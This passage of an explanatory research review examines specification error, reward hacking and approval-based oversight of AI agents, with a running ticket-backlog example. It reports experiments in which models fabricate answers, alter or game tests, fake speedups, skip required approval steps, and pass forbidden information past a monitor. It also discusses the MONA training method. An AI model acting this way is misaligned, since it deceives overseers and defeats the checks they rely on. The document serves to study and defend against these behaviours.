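The middle columns show that disappointment is a poor guide to whether selection helped. With 100 drafts the approver overestimates the winner by more than with 10, but the winner is also better. Selection helps even if the approver's errors are three times as large. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts then scores about 7.9 and is worth only about 0.8, which is still better than a draft picked at random.

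This disappointment is called the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased, because the option with the highest estimate is usually one with a positive error. In the paper's illustration, someone evaluates three options that are all worth zero, with errors like those in the table. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets zero.

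The curse weakens when the options really differ, because the chooser then picks the best one more often, but it weakens more slowly than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulation in a notice published in 2007. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. Drafts of the same plan are often close in value, so a manager choosing among them should expect a good deal of disappointment.

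Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before acting on them. In the ticket model, the managers would halve each score, which would not change the winner.

The adjustment can change which plan is chosen when some plans are harder to judge than others. Suppose a detailed plan scores 3, with the usual error, while a vague one scores 4, with an error twice as large. The detailed plan is worth 1.5 on average and the vague one only 0.8, but an approver who took the scores at face value would pick the vague one.

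To make this correction, a company has to estimate how large its approvers' errors are, which it can do by comparing scores with results for plans it has already run. There is some evidence that such corrections work in practice. Mudd et al. (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their version of the correction reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in real-world evaluations at Meta, even when the data departed substantially from the model's assumptions.

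### A few enormous errors

The last column of the table differs only in that the approver overrates one draft in a thousand by a further 20 points. If a set contains such drafts, the approver always picks one, and on average it is no better than a random draft. The chance that a set contains at least one is about 1% with 10 drafts, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000, so adding drafts improves the result at first and then makes it worse.

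*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for a system that, like a gate, accepts anything scoring above a threshold. An error is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If the score's error is heavy-tailed, sufficiently more so than the true value, and independent of that value, then as the threshold rises, the average value of what passes falls back toward that of a random option. If extreme errors become rare fast enough and value has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the average value without limit.

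The theorem supports the relocation argument only if the company had been choosing moderately and then began to search much harder, as when it goes from 100 drafts to 1,000. It doesn't show that strict selection is worse than random choice.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, including those for 16,000 texts written by a small chat model, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those reward models, but we can infer little from it about human approvers, who may misjudge a plan for different reasons.

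The assumption that errors are independent of value is probably the weaker part. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice, and they give an example where light tails don't help. The evaluator in the example judges very good and very bad options exactly but makes moderate errors about middling ones, so a very high score is much more likely to belong to an overrated middling option than to an excellent one. They say that the average value of the options that pass tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It tends to 1, the top of the middling range, but either way a stricter threshold stops helping.

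Score limits offer some protection. An approver who can only say yes or no can't give one plan a score of 20, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case. But limiting the score doesn't limit the damage an agent can do. In their example, a stock-trading agent no longer takes huge losses into account because its developers have capped its reward.

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a companion post to Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, recommends either limiting how hard a system optimizes or letting people keep correcting the measure. In the ticket model, limiting optimization would mean stopping at 100 drafts, but that limit is hard to choose because the enormous errors are so rare. If an auditor checks 100 random drafts, there is a 90% chance that none contains an enormous error. Auditing the highest-scoring drafts would be more informative because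 such errors end up there.

### Training on approvals

Now suppose the company trains the agent on approved plans. It starts with 80 good plans and 4 with hidden defects. Those are what a single review leaves of 100 first drafts if 20 are faulty and the managers catch 16. In every round, the agent writes each kind of plan in proportion to the approvals that kind received in the round before. After n rounds, the ratio of defective to good plans is

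(4/80) × (approval rate of defective plans / approval rate of good plans)^n

If the managers approve 95% of the plans with hidden defects and 90% of the good ones, the ratio of defective to good plans grows by a factor of about 15 in 50 rounds, and about 43% of the plans end up defective. If the two rates are swapped, about 0.3% end up defective. If the rates are equal, the defective share stays at 4.8% however long the training lasts.

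The outcome therefore depends on which kind of plan the managers like more. Defective plans could plausibly have a five-point advantage, because a good plan may have to mention that 200 customers are still waiting and that someone must phone them, while a defective one leaves this out and looks tidier. But if the managers have learned to look for such warnings, the good plans will have the advantage.

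The average catch rate can hide this. If we put back the 16 faulty plans that the managers caught, and later plans of that kind pass 5% of the time, the managers approve 90% of good plans but only 23% of faulty ones, which looks like a competent review. The faulty share falls from 20% to about 5% in the first two rounds, so a company that evaluated the training then would conclude that it had worked. But by that point the obvious faults have almost disappeared, and the hidden ones keep growing until they reach 43% of plans after 50 rounds.

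In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar process in a common method for training language models. In their model, bad answers eventually disappear if the checker accepts good answers more often than bad ones, and become dominant if it accepts bad answers more often. Random mistakes by the checker mainly slow this process. They tested the model on Python programming tasks by adding artificial errors to the reward, and accuracy began to fall at about the point they had predicted.

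The model uses a single acceptance rate for all bad answers at any one time, but that rate can change during training. In the ticket example, it rises from 23% to nearly 95% because the remaining faults are the ones the managers like. The checker starts out better than chance and ends up slightly worse than chance, even though the managers' standards haven't changed.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks whose original tests have natural errors that let some wrong programs pass. Over 400 training steps, the share of rewarded programs that failed a much larger set of tests stayed roughly flat, at 14.5% early on and 15.2% at the end. An audit confirmed that nearly half of the failing programs were wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems with the larger tests or how they were run.

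This resembles the case with equal approval rates. A wrong program that passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one, so when the attempts at a task include both, training doesn't favor either. People who read plans can prefer one passing plan to another, and if they prefer tidy plans, training would favor the tidier one. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, and he makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

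How the company collects its training plans also affects how many defective ones it trains on. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that repeated sampling gives flawed answers to hard problems more chances to enter the training data. Suppose the agent can't write a sound plan for a certain backlog, but each attempt has a 2% chance of getting past the managers. With 50 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one defective plan enters the training set. Limiting the number of attempts per backlog would keep most of these plans out, but it would also lose some sound plans for difficult cases.

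Developers can look for hidden defects before they start training. Zhang took 16 answers per task from each untrained model and checked whether those that passed the original tests also passed the larger set. This audit predicted quite well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). In the main experiment, on the tasks the audit had flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2% on the other tasks. The ticket company could similarly have the managers review a sample of plans, check the approved ones against customer records, and work out the approval rate for each kind of plan.

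Such an audit finds only the defects that the agent already produces. The ticket model has the same limit because training in it only multiplies existing kinds of plan. If the agent developed a new kind of hidden defect during training, both the audit and the forecast would be too optimistic.

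## Do better instructions remove specification error?

Fewer faulty plans would reach the managers if they gave the agent better instructions in the first place. How much better wording can help depends on what went wrong. Suppose again that waiting customers lose their place in the ticket queue. There are three possible causes:

- *Omission*: the managers wrote "clear the backlog without closing unresolved cases" and didn't mention archiving, so the agent had to guess.
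- *Wrong content*: the managers wrote that a ticket counts as resolved once the company has sent the last message. The agent followed this exactly and archived tickets that ended with "we'll look into it".
- *Non-compliance*: the managers wrote "never archive a ticket while the customer is waiting", and the agent archived such tickets anyway.

Strictly, non-compliance isn't a specification error, because the managers asked for what they wanted. But people tend to respond to all three failures by rewriting the instructions, which works much better for some of the failures than for others.

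### What instructions leave out

Language models meet many requirements that their prompts leave out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements for a task, then checked whether the answers also met the other 10. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

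The models were good at guessing requirements about format (70.7%) and poor at guessing ones that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. The managers' missing requirement is conditional because it matters only for tickets where the customer wrote last. An agent is therefore more likely to guess that the managers want a tidy summary than that they want those tickets left alone.

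Developers don't seem to be good at choosing which requirements to write down. Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from prompts that developers had published, and the models met 65.2% of these without being told, so including those lengthens the prompt and changes little.

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may also stop doing so after an update. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. A company's agent that has always left waiting customers alone could stop doing so after an update, even if nobody has changed the instructions.

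Models usually follow a requirement when it is written down. The models followed 98.7% of requirements when each was stated alone. But when a prompt stated 19 at once, GPT-4o followed 85.0%, and Llama 3.3, a smaller model, followed 79.7%. GPT-4o therefore missed about three requirements per answer. At the rate for single requirements, it would have missed about one requirement in every four answers.

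Some of the requirements conflicted, but the models followed many of them less often for no obvious reason. GPT-4o, for instance, became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples. So part of the error moves to another line of the same instructions. The managers add a sentence about archiving, and the agent follows it but stops following an older sentence about refunds. Newer models can probably follow longer lists than these could, but presumably not lists of any length.

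Yang and colleagues used a search algorithm to choose which requirements to state in a prompt and which to leave to the model. This raised average accuracy by 3.8% and made the prompts more than 40% shorter. The method needs an automatic test for every requirement, including the unstated ones, so it can't help with a requirement that nobody has thought of, as happened when the managers left out archiving.

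People who use agents every day have trouble judging how much instruction to give them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from one large technology company. One said they "don't always know in advance" how much guidance an agent needs, or when giving that guidance takes more effort than the agent saves. One kept telling the agent to write its code in Python even where that seemed obvious. Another complained that a high-level plan produces high-level code. If the plan says to include a stop on the way from X to Y, the agent writes the stop into the route, when the code should have let the user set how long the stop lasts.

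Many of these developers split the work into small pieces so that the agent had fewer decisions to guess at. They also drafted plans with the agent. A draft plan can expose an omission by showing how the agent has filled at least some of the gaps. However, several developers later treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done.

### Letting the agent stop and ask

Managers could have the agent look for some of the gaps itself and ask when something is unclear. Models sometimes do this. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier research in which chat models responded to incomplete requests in ways that included hedging, refusing and asking for clarification. But Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which models often failed to notice that a request was ambiguous.

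One experiment shows how much giving a model an acceptable way out can change its behavior. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a folder of small tasks, each described in its own file, and left one file empty. The missing task was to summarize an article. The models knew that a script would check their work and that it checked only whether every task had an answer in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the script, and made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

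The researchers then added a sentence telling the models to skip any task they couldn't solve. Invented answers fell to under 3% of runs for every model except xAI's Grok, where they fell to 7%. This is a real reduction in error, because the user learns that something is missing and can supply it. A similar option helped less on programming problems with a faulty test. Averaged over these settings, the OpenAI and xAI models improved a great deal, while the other companies' models stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

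An empty file is easy to notice, however, while the ticket backlog has no visible blank, and an agent that has never considered who wrote last on a ticket has no reason to ask about it. Suppose the instructions leave ten important decisions open, the agent notices six of them and asks, and the managers answer 90% of its questions correctly. On average, asking settles 5.4 of the ten decisions correctly. The agent still guesses at four, and for the remaining 0.6 it has a wrong answer that counts as an instruction.

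A vague question can hide a fault, just as a vague plan can. If the agent asks "May I archive old tickets?", the managers will probably agree, but not if it adds that the customer sent the last message on 200 of them. But an agent that mentions this has already found the problem, and even a careless manager is likely to give the right answer.

### Following the words or the purpose

More precise instructions don't help if the managers have specified the wrong thing. If they define a ticket as resolved once the company has sent the last message, an agent that follows instructions perfectly will drop every customer who received a holding reply. An agent that sometimes ignored the definition might do less harm than one that always followed it.

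An agent can avoid some of this damage by treating an instruction as evidence of what its writer wants, rather than as the target itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for rewards. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a goal, without considering lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may later drive across lava, because the reward doesn't penalize it. The paper's robot instead considers which true goals would have led a sensible designer to choose that reward for the terrain she had in mind. Because that terrain had no lava, the reward is no evidence either way about lava, and a cautious robot goes around it.

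The same reasoning works for written instructions. Suppose the agent starts out 80% confident that the managers would object to archiving a waiting customer's ticket. It then reads "without closing unresolved cases", which doesn't mention archiving. What it should conclude depends on when the managers wrote the sentence:

- If the ticket system had no archive command at the time, managers who object to archiving and managers who don't would have written the same thing. The agent should stay 80% confident.
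- If the command already existed, the silence is some evidence that they don't mind. Suppose managers who object would forget to mention archiving 30% of the time, and managers who don't object would leave it out 90% of the time. The agent's confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or about 57%.

In both cases an objection is more likely than not, so the agent should ask before it archives anything. An agent that reads its instructions literally would archive the tickets in both.

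This approach removes the error only if the agent has realistic beliefs about the managers. If it assumed that managers who object would forget to mention archiving just 5% of the time, its confidence that they object would fall to 18%, and it might go ahead. The error would then be in the agent's beliefs about the managers, which they can't see or edit. An agent that interprets instructions by their purpose can also overrule a sound one. For example, the managers might have a legal reason for an odd rule about deleting records, but the agent might decide that they can't have meant it.

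Current models seem to differ in whether they lean toward following the procedure or meeting the user's need. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by having a language model review complete records of coding sessions, including the agent's messages, file edits and tests. GPT-5.5 was better at following the required procedure, such as using the right message format and waiting for the user's confirmation. Opus 4.7 was better at covering what the user needed without breaking other parts of the program. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, wrote the individual reviews behind the comparison, so a judge's bias toward its own family can't easily explain Opus's advantage. In the ticket example, waiting for the managers to approve a plan is part of the procedure, and making sure that nobody is left waiting is the need behind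 it.

Software can enforce a rule about what an agent may do, but it can't easily enforce what a user meant. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems treat the two separately. For example, an agent may have permission to use the archive command but not to drop customers. They also want users to be able to reject one action without rejecting the whole approach, or the reverse.

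Writing good rules in advance is hard. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action by hand or leaving the decisions to a model. Someone writing rules has to decide what will matter before seeing the particular action, which an approver can look at.

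### Telling agents not to cheat

The remaining failure occurs when an agent could follow a sound instruction but doesn't. The simplest remedy is to state the instruction more firmly. Researchers have tested this mostly on programming tasks, with very different results.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a description might call for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. No solution that followed the description could pass, so every pass was cheating. They tried several prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests. In the loosest, they told the model to follow the description and pass all tests. In the strictest, they told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to write code just to pass it.

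*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, gives a much more discouraging result. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a training script run faster without changing its output. o3 often produced a plan to fake the speedup, for example by computing the answer beforehand. METR added various sentences to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat.

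A participant in a BlueDot AI safety course later repeated METR's task with ten runs per prompt and used GPT-5 to judge whether o3 had cheated.

| Experiment | Model | Change in wording | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, short problems | GPT-5 | Loosest prompt to strictest | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, short problems | o3 | Loosest prompt to strictest | over 85% | 33% |
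| Zhong and colleagues, larger projects | GPT-5 | Looser prompt to strict | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues, larger projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | Looser prompt to strict | 55% | 50% |
| METR | o3 | "Please do not cheat" | 80% | 80% |
| METR | o3 | Use only methods the designer likely intended | 80% | 95% |
| METR | o3 | "Please do not reward hack" | 80% | 70% |
| BlueDot | o3 | Cheating leads to disqualification | 100% | 30% |

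METR's samples are too small to show that its sentences had no effect. The difference between 80% and 70% is two runs out of 20, and the rise from 80% to 95% is three. But a drop like the one from 92% to 1% would have been clear even in samples this small.

These results probably differ partly because some prompts left out an instruction the models needed. The loosest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* required two incompatible things, a correct function and a pass on every test. A second prompt dropped the requirement to pass the tests but still didn't cover what to do with a wrong test, and both GPT-5 and o3 went on cheating more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt included that instruction, so part of the large improvement came from fixing an omission, which can be done effectively by rewording a prompt.

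In METR's tests, o3 seems to have known that some of its plans went against the user's intention. When METR showed it one of its cheating plans from another task and asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. If a model already recognizes a plan as cheating, telling it not to cheat adds little. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably judged its actions to be what the user wanted, and METR suggests that models may treat these tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. When METR told o3 that researchers would use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease, so it should take no shortcuts, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

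The course project gives similar evidence. Telling o3 that it couldn't copy the finished model and had to train its own made no difference, even though that was exactly how it cheated. A threat of disqualification cut cheating from ten runs to three. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs, but it comes from one task and one judge, and the participant called the effect brittle. It might fade if an agent kept notes and learned that nobody was ever disqualified.

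The 2026 results fall between these extremes. In eight settings, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a particular exploit. In a sales setting, the model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In a customer-service setting, it could raise its ratings by sending the feedback link mainly to friendly customers. The instruction reduced exploitation in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely exploited the settings anyway. It cut invalid sales to almost zero but made only a small difference on the programming tasks. The researchers expect smaller effects in real use, because people can't name an exploit they haven't thought of.

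Forbidding one exploit also leaves the others open. Every prompt in *ImpossibleBench* forbade changing the tests, but the Claude models still cheated mostly by changing them. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but they also found ways around the rule. Some of their programs returned an object that claimed to equal whatever the test compared it with, and others counted how often the test had called them and returned different outputs for the same input. In these cases the model followed the instruction, and the error moved to something the prompt didn't forbid. Similarly, a ticket agent told not to archive a waiting customer's ticket could merge it into another ticket, or mark it "pending" so that it disappears from the list.

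Zhong and colleagues reduced cheating more by changing the task than by only making the wording stricter. On the larger projects, letting the model stop and flag the task for a person lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only stopped models from altering them but not from using other workarounds. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also worsened performance on ordinary tasks.

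They also found that letting a model submit again after a failed attempt raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. Letting a model redraft a rejected plan could similarly produce both more sound plans and more plans that game the review.

All these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so the exact rates are out of date, but the cause may persist in newer models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewarded them for solving problems, often mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. The models exploited their instructions between 32% and 170% more often after this training, and adding a sentence to the prompt doesn't change what the training rewarded.

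### Instructions to wait for approval

A plan review itself depends on an instruction when only a sentence telling the agent to wait keeps it from starting work. *AgentLens* gives some idea of how reliably agents follow such instructions. Podivilov and colleagues, most of whom work at a company that makes a coding assistant, built 16 coding scenarios from interviews with programmers and records of real use. Many scenarios required the agent to work in numbered steps and stop for confirmation between them. The researchers ran each scenario twice, once with a relaxed simulated user and once with an irritable one, for a total of 32 sessions per agent.

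Of 32 reviews of the working habits of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 11 criticized its workflow discipline, including skipping steps and starting work before approval. A separate set of reviews, which covered only instruction following, found such problems in at least 15 of the 32 sessions. In one session, the agent jumped from step 2 to step 8. In others, it edited files when it was only supposed to explore the project.

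These counts combine several faults, so the share of sessions in which the agent acted before approval must be lower, perhaps much lower. Gemini ranked twelfth among the 17 combinations of model and software that the researchers tested. The best combination, which used Opus 4.7, scored 75 out of 100 for following instructions, and Gemini scored 52. A language model assigned both scores, and Podivilov and colleagues haven't yet published a study of how well such ratings agree with people's.

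Some agents may complete more work by skipping required pauses. When Podivilov and colleagues compared two DeepSeek models, the faster one followed required pauses and file boundaries less strictly and completed more work within the time allowed. A company that judged agents by finished tasks could therefore choose the one that waits less. Software that blocks edits until the user approves, as Claude Code's plan mode normally does, avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the agent to wait.

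This suggests that the ticket managers should focus on adding a few lines the agent couldn't have guessed, such as who counts as waiting, and on telling it that it may stop when something doesn't fit. That should remove real errors with little effort. They can't expect better wording to supply a requirement nobody thought of or to correct a rule they believe is right, so whoever reads the plan has to catch those faults. Deliberate disobedience is the hardest fault for a reader to catch, because an agent can submit a sound plan, get approval, and then do something else. Guarding against that requires limits in the software or a check of the tickets afterwards.

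## What changes when agents are trained on approval of their steps instead of outcomes?

Removing the archive command stops a ticket agent from archiving tickets, but it doesn't change what the agent learned to aim for in training. If developers reward an agent for how the backlog looks at the end of the month, training favours any series of actions that makes it look good, including one whose early actions only make the final check easier to pass.

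*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that removes the reward for such preparation. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Developers train the agent to choose each action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent's training is myopic, or short-sighted, so any foresight has to come from the overseer. The idea goes back to Christiano's approval-directed agents, but Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned it into a training method and tested it.

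### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

In *single-step reward hacking*, an agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, such as a chatbot telling users what they want to hear. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an agent gets a high total reward from an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to, so one chat message or one web request can count as a step.

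Suppose the managers let the ticket agent write the checks they will run at the end of the month. The agent writes "no open ticket is older than 14 days" and then archives every ticket older than that. This is a multi-step hack, because writing the easy check earns little by itself, and the archiving would have failed a better check, such as phoning ten customers.

Farquhar and colleagues consider these hacks much harder to detect than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences than single actions, an early step can weaken the evaluation of a later one, and a long sequence can lead to situations nobody has seen before. They compare this with move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good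 move. When the reward is flawed, people may not be able to tell whether a strange strategy with a high score is brilliant or exploits the flaw.

### What the agent maximizes

Let r₁ be the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next one, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … until the task ends,

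where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later rewards and adds one term:

r₁ + A₁

The approval, A₁, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In the ticket example, suppose the managers rate the agent's checks as soon as it writes them. The later reward is the share of checks that the backlog passes, and γ is 1. The numbers are invented.

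| Checks the agent writes | Managers' rating | Share passed later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Easy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training favours the easy checks because their total of 1.7 is higher than the 1.4 for the thorough checks. With MONA, only the ratings count in the first step, so training favours the thorough checks. In the second step, the agent tries to pass as many of those checks as it can, which now requires helping customers, so the managers get a better result despite the lower total.

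If the managers rate the easy checks even slightly lower than the other kind, MONA trains the agent away from them, whether or not the managers recognize the trick. If they rated both kinds at 0.8, MONA wouldn't train the agent toward either, and if they gave the easy ones 0.9, it would train the agent toward those.

The two methods can use the same ratings. The managers rate the first step in both cases, but under ordinary training the later reward outweighs their rating. So rating each step, which researchers call *process supervision*, doesn't prevent multi-step hacking if developers still train the agent on the sum of rewards across steps.

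### What the agent no longer has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues make this precise with the idea of a *control incentive*. Roughly, an agent has a control incentive over something if influencing that thing could raise the agent's score. They prove in Theorem 3.1 that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later situation or reward. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has one over all of them until the task ends.

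The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive over something exactly when a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to something that counts toward its score. Ordinary training counts every later reward, so the chains run through all the later situations. MONA leaves later rewards out of the current action's score, so the chains end with the current step.

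This works even when nobody has anticipated the particular trick. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money that discovers it can do so by emailing malicious software to people. A scanner detects the malicious code, and the developers penalize the agent for it. Under ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers argue that it would not learn this under MONA, because compressed code doesn't look any more useful to the overseer than uncompressed code.

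The theorem is about the score that training maximizes. A trained model could still pursue some other goal through goal misgeneralization, and plan many steps ahead to reach it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that none will occur.

The theorem also leaves the agent with a reason to control the approval itself. A MONA agent can gain by making the managers *think* its checks are thorough.

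### How this differs from plan review

Like someone who reviews a plan, the overseer in MONA judges a proposal before its results are known. But MONA uses approval as a reward in training, whereas approval in a product such as Claude Code only decides whether the agent can proceed. If developers trained that agent on final outcomes, it may still have learned to take early steps that influence a later evaluation, and the approval step does not undo that.

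A plan also usually covers many actions. If a company trained an agent on ratings of whole plans, each plan would count as one step under MONA. If the managers then approved the proposal to archive tickets after 14 days without noticing the customers it drops, the proposal would be a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't prevent.

David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, said in a 2025 podcast interview with Filan that standard training of chatbots on human feedback is basically MONA already, because people typically rate one response at a time. He said MONA would differ from standard training for agents that work for a day. Developers might let the agent work for an hour and then judge whether its approach is good, instead of evaluating the final result.

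### Letting a model write its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues built an experiment in which a model helped define how its work would be judged. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for it, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program to pass those tests. A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but it was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

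The researchers trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, ten times each, using the same ratings. The only difference was that under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also affected how the model learned to write tests. They measured real performance with a separate set of good tests that were not used in training.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed all ten. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always returned the same value. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on the held-out tests.

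With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on the held-out tests. For the sorting problem, the model simply sorted the list. Farquhar and colleagues also confirmed that the MONA model had tried the multi-step hack during training, so the difference wasn't just that only one model had happened to discover it.

The ordinary model began narrowing its tests before the hack was obvious. After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were writing better programs. But on a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary model was hacking heavily. A developer who looked only at the programs at 400 steps would have seen both models improving.

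In the interview, Filan asked why MONA didn't produce trivial tests too, since a trivial test is still correct. Lindner answered that the rating model probably rated fuller tests somewhat higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. He expected that training in such a version would favor neither trivial nor fuller tests, and that the model would keep writing the kind of tests it started with.

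The result therefore depends more on the approver than it first appears. MONA removed the extra reward that easy tests earned in the second step, but the small advantage for good tests came from the rating model's preference for them. Lindner considers that preference realistic, because a person who can't fully evaluate a set of tests would still find ten identical ones odd. It would be less realistic where the bad option looks tidier, as a plan might if it didn't mention the 200 waiting customers.

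MONA didn't prevent single-step hacks either. Some programs hard-coded the expected output for each test input instead of solving the problem. Lindner said this happened more often under ordinary training, but he didn't know why. The penalty for long programs, an ordinary fix for a hack that people can see, discouraged it.

To get these results, the researchers had to weaken Gemini by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. It was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have improved it little. The researchers believe the instruction affected the training in subtle ways.

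A second experiment, which used loan applications, had a similar two-step structure. Ordinary training taught the model to pass forbidden information to its later step without alerting a monitor, but training with MONA did not.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Both of those tasks had only two steps. To study longer ones, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. But the agent earns a point for every box, so it can score twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. It loses 0.01 points for each move and has 50 moves.

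To produce the approval ratings, the researchers built a policy that does the task as intended, then rated each move by the expected reward if that policy acted from then on. Blocking the camera earns no special approval because that policy would never take advantage of the blocked camera.

The experiment varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which the agent counts rewards. A horizon of 1 is MONA and a horizon of 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning. With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few moves and eventually from all of them. In a version where blocking the camera required moving more boxes, the agent began doing it only at longer horizons.

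The researchers also added random errors to the approval. An agent trained on less accurate approval needs a longer horizon to do the task at all, so the range of horizons at which it can do the task without hacking shrinks. Lindner told Filan that even with noisy approval, a fairly wide range of horizons worked, roughly 5 to 15 steps. He had expected the noise to do more harm.

Lindner acknowledged in the same interview that random errors are an easy test. They rarely favour the same subtle trick repeatedly, whereas a blind spot favours it every time. The relocation argument is about blind spots, so the noise experiment is weak evidence against it.

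Another test gives better evidence that MONA changes what training rewards. When the researchers used MONA to train an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent stopped doing so and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent that started from scratch.

A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward or more hacking. The paper includes a small counterexample, which can be written with these rewards:

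| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | +1 | −10 | +100 |
| Lower path | −1 | +10 | −100 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 on the upper path with +9 on the lower, takes the lower path and ends with −91. An agent that looks all three steps ahead takes the upper path again. Similarly, a MONA agent could start a harmful strategy by accident if the first step earned high approval. Lindner said the team had not found a set of assumptions they were happy with that would give a guarantee. The team expects such accidents to be much less dangerous than a search for harmful strategies.

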